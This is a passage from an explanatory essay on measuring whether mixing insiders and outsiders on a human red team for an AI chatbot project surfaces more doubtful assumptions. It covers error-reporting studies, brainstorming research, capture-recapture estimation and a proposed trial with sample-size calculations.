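Challenges to sound premises are false alarms. A researcher who didn't count them would give a perfect score to a team that objected to everything. In the table, the mixed team challenged five of the eight false premises but also four of the eight sound ones. The same-project team challenged fewer of both, so the mixed team may have been more willing to object without being much better at judging what to object to. False alarms still count as dissent, but a developer would want to know how much time the team's objections are likely to waste.

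Changes to the project show whether a review had any effect, but they depend heavily on managers. The same-project team's five changes might all be one-hour repairs to the safety filter, whereas one of the mixed team's objections would require new support staff. Counting only changes would also have hidden that the game developers who held premortems saw the danger of complexity, since few of them acted on it.

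### Reporting more faults or having more faults

A count can be badly misleading when it depends on people's willingness to speak. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. Edmondson expected units with better leaders and better working relationships to have fewer errors, but the count was higher in those units.

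For six months, trained investigators checked patients' charts daily, visited the units and collected confidential reports from staff. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units. Separately, nurses, doctors and pharmacists rated their units in a survey. Units whose nurse managers scored higher for coaching tended to have higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74.

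Edmondson's explanation was that the number of detected errors depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Several findings support this:

- A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit.
- Errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that also showed up in the charts, it was 0.31.
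- Harmful drug reactions that did not involve a human mistake, and so gave nobody a reason to hide them, had no relationship with the features of the units that she tested.

With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also accepted that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they reported, so her data can't show whether the open units were safer. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse in one of the stricter units said a mistake had made her feel like a naughty two-year-old, while managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. Munn, Lynn and Knafl (2023), in *A study of error reporting by nurses*, surveyed more than 650 nurses and nurse managers and also stressed the importance of inclusive leaders and psychological safety for speaking up.

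A red team's count also depends on both what its members notice and what they are willing to say. If the mixed team raises 11 dissenting assumptions and the same-project team raises 6, the outsiders may have noticed more, or they may have felt freer to say what everyone noticed. Planted flaws do not separate these two explanations, because a member can notice a planted flaw and keep quiet about it. The difference may also have nothing to do with outsiders if the mixed team reviews a project with a relaxed manager and the same-project team reviews one with a frightening manager.

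### Private lists and the effect of talking

The private lists that members write before the team meets can help show whether those who did not mention a problem had noticed it. If no engineer mentions the English-only assumption in the meeting and none of them listed it, they probably did not notice it. If two of them had listed it, those two did notice it.

The lists have to be truly private. In one of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, 36 students thought aloud alone about questions such as how to improve life in the suburbs. They produced an average of about 26 ideas per question when they believed that judges were listening or that other students would see a video of them, and about 47 when they expected neither. An engineer who thinks the head of the launch will read her list may likewise leave out the doubts that matter most. Someone outside the project should collect the lists and remove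 the names.

Researchers can pool these lists, counting each idea once, and treat the people who worked alone as a nominal group. Comparing a nominal group with a group that talked shows the effect of talking. In 18 of the 22 experiments that Diehl and Stroebe reviewed, nominal groups produced more ideas than groups of the same size that talked, and in the other four there was no difference. In their own first experiment, school students had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. When members expected the researchers to assess them individually, nominal groups of four averaged 84 ideas, compared with 32 for groups that talked. When they expected a collective assessment, the averages were 65 and 24.

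Most of the productivity loss in brainstorming groups came from having to take turns, which psychologists call production blocking, rather than from fear of criticism. In Diehl and Stroebe's fourth experiment, students sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when someone else was speaking. Groups whose members had to wait until the lights were off averaged 38 ideas if they could hear one another and 46 if they could not. Groups that could ignore the lights averaged 103. A later review, *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, also discusses production blocking.

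A doubt that appears on a private list but not in the discussion therefore doesn't prove self-censorship, because the member may never have had a turn to speak. Comparing the two kinds of team helps, since both have to take turns. Suppose the same-project team's pooled lists contain 9 dissenting assumptions, of which 6 reach the report, while the mixed team's contain 22, of which 11 do. The mixed team noticed many more but lost a larger share, half instead of a third. Fear of strangers could explain part of the extra loss, but the mixed team also had more items to cover in the same time. Both teams should therefore have enough time to read out every item, or a way to hand in notes during the meeting.

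The lists have two other drawbacks. Writing them probably improves the discussion, so a researcher who wants to know how ordinary red teams behave should have some teams skip this step. A report may also include an assumption that nobody had listed, because one person's remark prompted another to think of it. The researcher therefore has to trace each item from list to report, since an item the team dropped and one it added would cancel out in the totals.

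### Estimating what both teams missed

Neither team's list shows how many doubtful assumptions both teams missed. The capture-recapture method estimates this number from the overlap between the two lists. Biologists devised it to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If a large share of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably a large share of the population.

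For two red teams, the formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of items on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one team lists 20 doubtful assumptions, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of everything, its 20 items imply a total of 20 × 15/10 = 30. The teams have seen 25 between them, so about five remain.

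Now suppose the two teams are close colleagues and 14 items are on both lists. The estimate falls to 20 × 15/14, or about 21.4, and the teams have already found 21 between them. The search looks complete, although the project might rest on 50 doubtful assumptions. The lists may overlap because the colleagues all notice the same things, but the formula treats a large overlap as evidence that little is left to find.

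The estimate is reliable only if each item is equally easy to find and the two teams search independently. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors' findings overlap more when they collaborate and less when they specialise. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), software engineers have used the method for inspections since 1992 and have often found that it underestimates the number of defects. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute the underestimates to assumptions that software projects do not fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience.

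*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on eight requirements documents that NASA's software staff had inspected. Each document had between 15 and 29 known defects. Most estimates were too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best versions, which allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error between 5% and 16%. The inspectors had worked separately, so the method would probably do worse with colleagues who had discussed the chatbot every week for a year.

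A more serious problem for a study of composition is that the error depends on who is on the team. The invented insider from earlier notices an assumption about software with probability 0.8 and one about tenants with probability 0.2, and the outsider has the reverse probabilities. Suppose the chatbot project has 25 doubtful assumptions of each kind and two people review it separately. The table shows the results they would get if every number matched its average.

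| Pair of reviewers | Items on each list | Items on both | Items seen | Estimated total | Share apparently found | Share really found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two insiders | 25 | 17 | 33 | 37 | 90% | 66% |
| An insider and the outsider | 25 | 8 | 42 | 78 | 54% | 84% |

The insider and the outsider find nine more assumptions than the two insiders do, but the formula makes their search look much less complete, so a developer who used it to choose between the pairs would pick the worse one. The method is more useful as a warning within a single review. Little overlap between two lists suggests that much remains to be found, or that the reviewers have different strengths. A large overlap is fairly reassuring if the reviewers are an insider and an outsider, but not if they are colleagues.

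### A trial that could answer the question

The main obstacle to a good trial is that researchers can't randomly assign people to be insiders on an existing project. The chatbot's engineers chose their jobs or were chosen by a manager, so they may differ from outsiders in skill or temperament. A researcher could avoid this by creating new projects. She would recruit engineers and other specialists from several organisations and randomly assign them to teams of four within their own organisation. Each team would then spend a few weeks building a small AI product from a written brief containing the planted premises, both false and sound.

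She would then assign each project at random to one of three kinds of red team, again with four members:

- A same-project team, consisting of the four people who built the product.
- A same-organisation team, consisting of four people who work for the same employer but built other products.
- A mixed team, consisting of two of the builders and two people from another organisation.

The same-project and same-organisation teams share an employer, so if the same-organisation teams raise more dissenting assumptions, the likely reason is that their members did not build the product. The mixed teams test the arrangement that developers are most likely to consider, but unlike the same-organisation teams, they include both people who built the product and people from another employer. A fourth group of outsiders only would help to separate these two effects, but would add considerable cost.

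All the teams need the same hours, instructions and access to documents, test results and the product. Unequal access is one reason the blind audit by Marks and colleagues cannot show the effect of membership. The researcher should balance the groups for general expertise, perhaps with a short test before she assigns anyone. She should not equalise what people remember about the project, because that knowledge is part of being an insider. Outsiders' briefings should count towards their hours, or a mixed team would get extra time.

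If the researcher pays everyone and keeps the reports from their managers, she isolates the effect of membership. But she also removes the fear of contradicting a boss, which may be a large part of the difference that composition makes in a real company. Keeping the managers involved would be more realistic, but the results would then depend on which managers took part.

Each member would write a private list, the team would meet, and the researcher would record the discussion and collect a report. Two blind coders would then count the distinct dissenting assumptions at each stage. The main result should be the count from the final report. The researcher should announce this before the trial starts, because with six measures to choose from, it is easy to find one that favours the expected answer. With planted premises, the researcher can measure what share of a known set each team challenged.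 For natural flaws, which the builders introduced themselves, the researcher could let ordinary people use the products afterwards and see which objections turn out to be right.

Half the teams of each kind would also carry out a key assumptions check, while the others would spend the same time reviewing the project however they liked. This crossed design tests whether the procedure helps, and whether it helps a same-project team enough to perform as well as a mixed one.

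### How many teams it would take

The members of a team influence one another, so 64 teams of four provide 64 independent observations, not 256. Counting each member or objection separately would make the result look far more certain than it is. Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment had 48 participants in 12 groups, and they based their main tests on the 12 group scores. So few scores were enough because nominal groups produced more than two and a half times as many ideas as interacting groups. There is no reason to expect such a large effect from changing a red team's members.

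Researchers usually express the size of an effect as a standardised difference, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much teams of the same kind vary. If the number of dissenting assumptions has a standard deviation of 4, a difference of two assumptions gives d = 0.5. The number of teams needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

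Here 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 63 teams per group for d = 0.5 and 25 for d = 0.8. The researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same data, and correcting for this raises the numbers to 64 and 26.

Three groups would therefore need 192 teams to detect the smaller difference, or 78 to detect the larger one. If each team has four people, and everyone builds one product and reviews one, the study would need 768 or 312 participants. These figures assume that the researcher has chosen two groups to compare in advance, such as same-project teams and mixed teams. Comparing every pair of groups would require more participants.

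The crossed part of the trial needs even more teams. With 64 teams of each kind, half of them using the key assumptions check, the researcher could measure the check's average effect well. But she could reliably detect a change in the gap between same-project and mixed teams only if that change was about one standard deviation or more. Detecting a change half that size would take about 250 teams of each kind. A smaller trial might find no significant change in the gap, which a manager could easily misread as proof that the check works equally well for both kinds of team.

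Even a trial with 192 teams could underestimate how much a same-project team misses, because its insiders would have worked on the product for only a few weeks. People who have worked on a product for a year are more attached to it and have had more time to forget what they took for granted. The trial could also underestimate the insiders' advantage, since they would have had little time to learn undocumented things about the product.

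### A cheaper comparison inside one company

A developer could estimate the effect of composition from a single project with about twelve people. Six members of the chatbot project and six people from outside it each spend the same few hours with the same documents and write a private list of dissenting assumptions. Blind coders merge the duplicates. The developer then counts the distinct assumptions each possible team would have listed, and averages the counts separately for the 15 possible teams of four insiders and the 120 possible teams of three insiders and one outsider. The difference between the two averages estimates how much a team gains by exchanging one insider for an outsider.

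Briand and colleagues did something similar in 1997, when they combined six inspectors of one document into 15 simulated pairs. Because the same inspectors appeared in many pairs, they did not treat the pairs as independent when comparing methods, and instead reduced the results to one figure per document. A developer should likewise take only one figure from each project. If the developer repeated the exercise on six projects and the mixed teams did better every time, the result would be hard to dismiss as luck, since with no real difference and no ties it would happen about once in 64 attempts.

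These are nominal groups, whose members don't meet, so the comparison shows only what people notice. To study whether people speak up, the developer could have the twelve meet in three real teams: four insiders, four outsiders, and two of each. The private lists would show which doubts disappeared in each meeting. Each project would have only one team of each kind, so the results would be anecdotal at first, but they could be pooled over several years.

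The design has other weaknesses. The insiders did not become insiders at random, and outsiders who volunteer may enjoy finding fault. If the head of the launch picks the outsiders, she may choose people who think like her, so the developer should draw names by lot from everyone with suitable skills. The engineers' lists may also be short because they raised some doubts months ago and fixed the problems. Asking them to list those earlier doubts separately would help, although they may have forgotten some.

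The developer would not have planted any premises, so it would not know the total, but it could check some objections later. For example, a week of trial messages would show how many tenants write in Portuguese. The company may prefer one answer, perhaps the one that saves it the cost of outsiders, so someone with no stake in the project should collect the lists and choose the coders.
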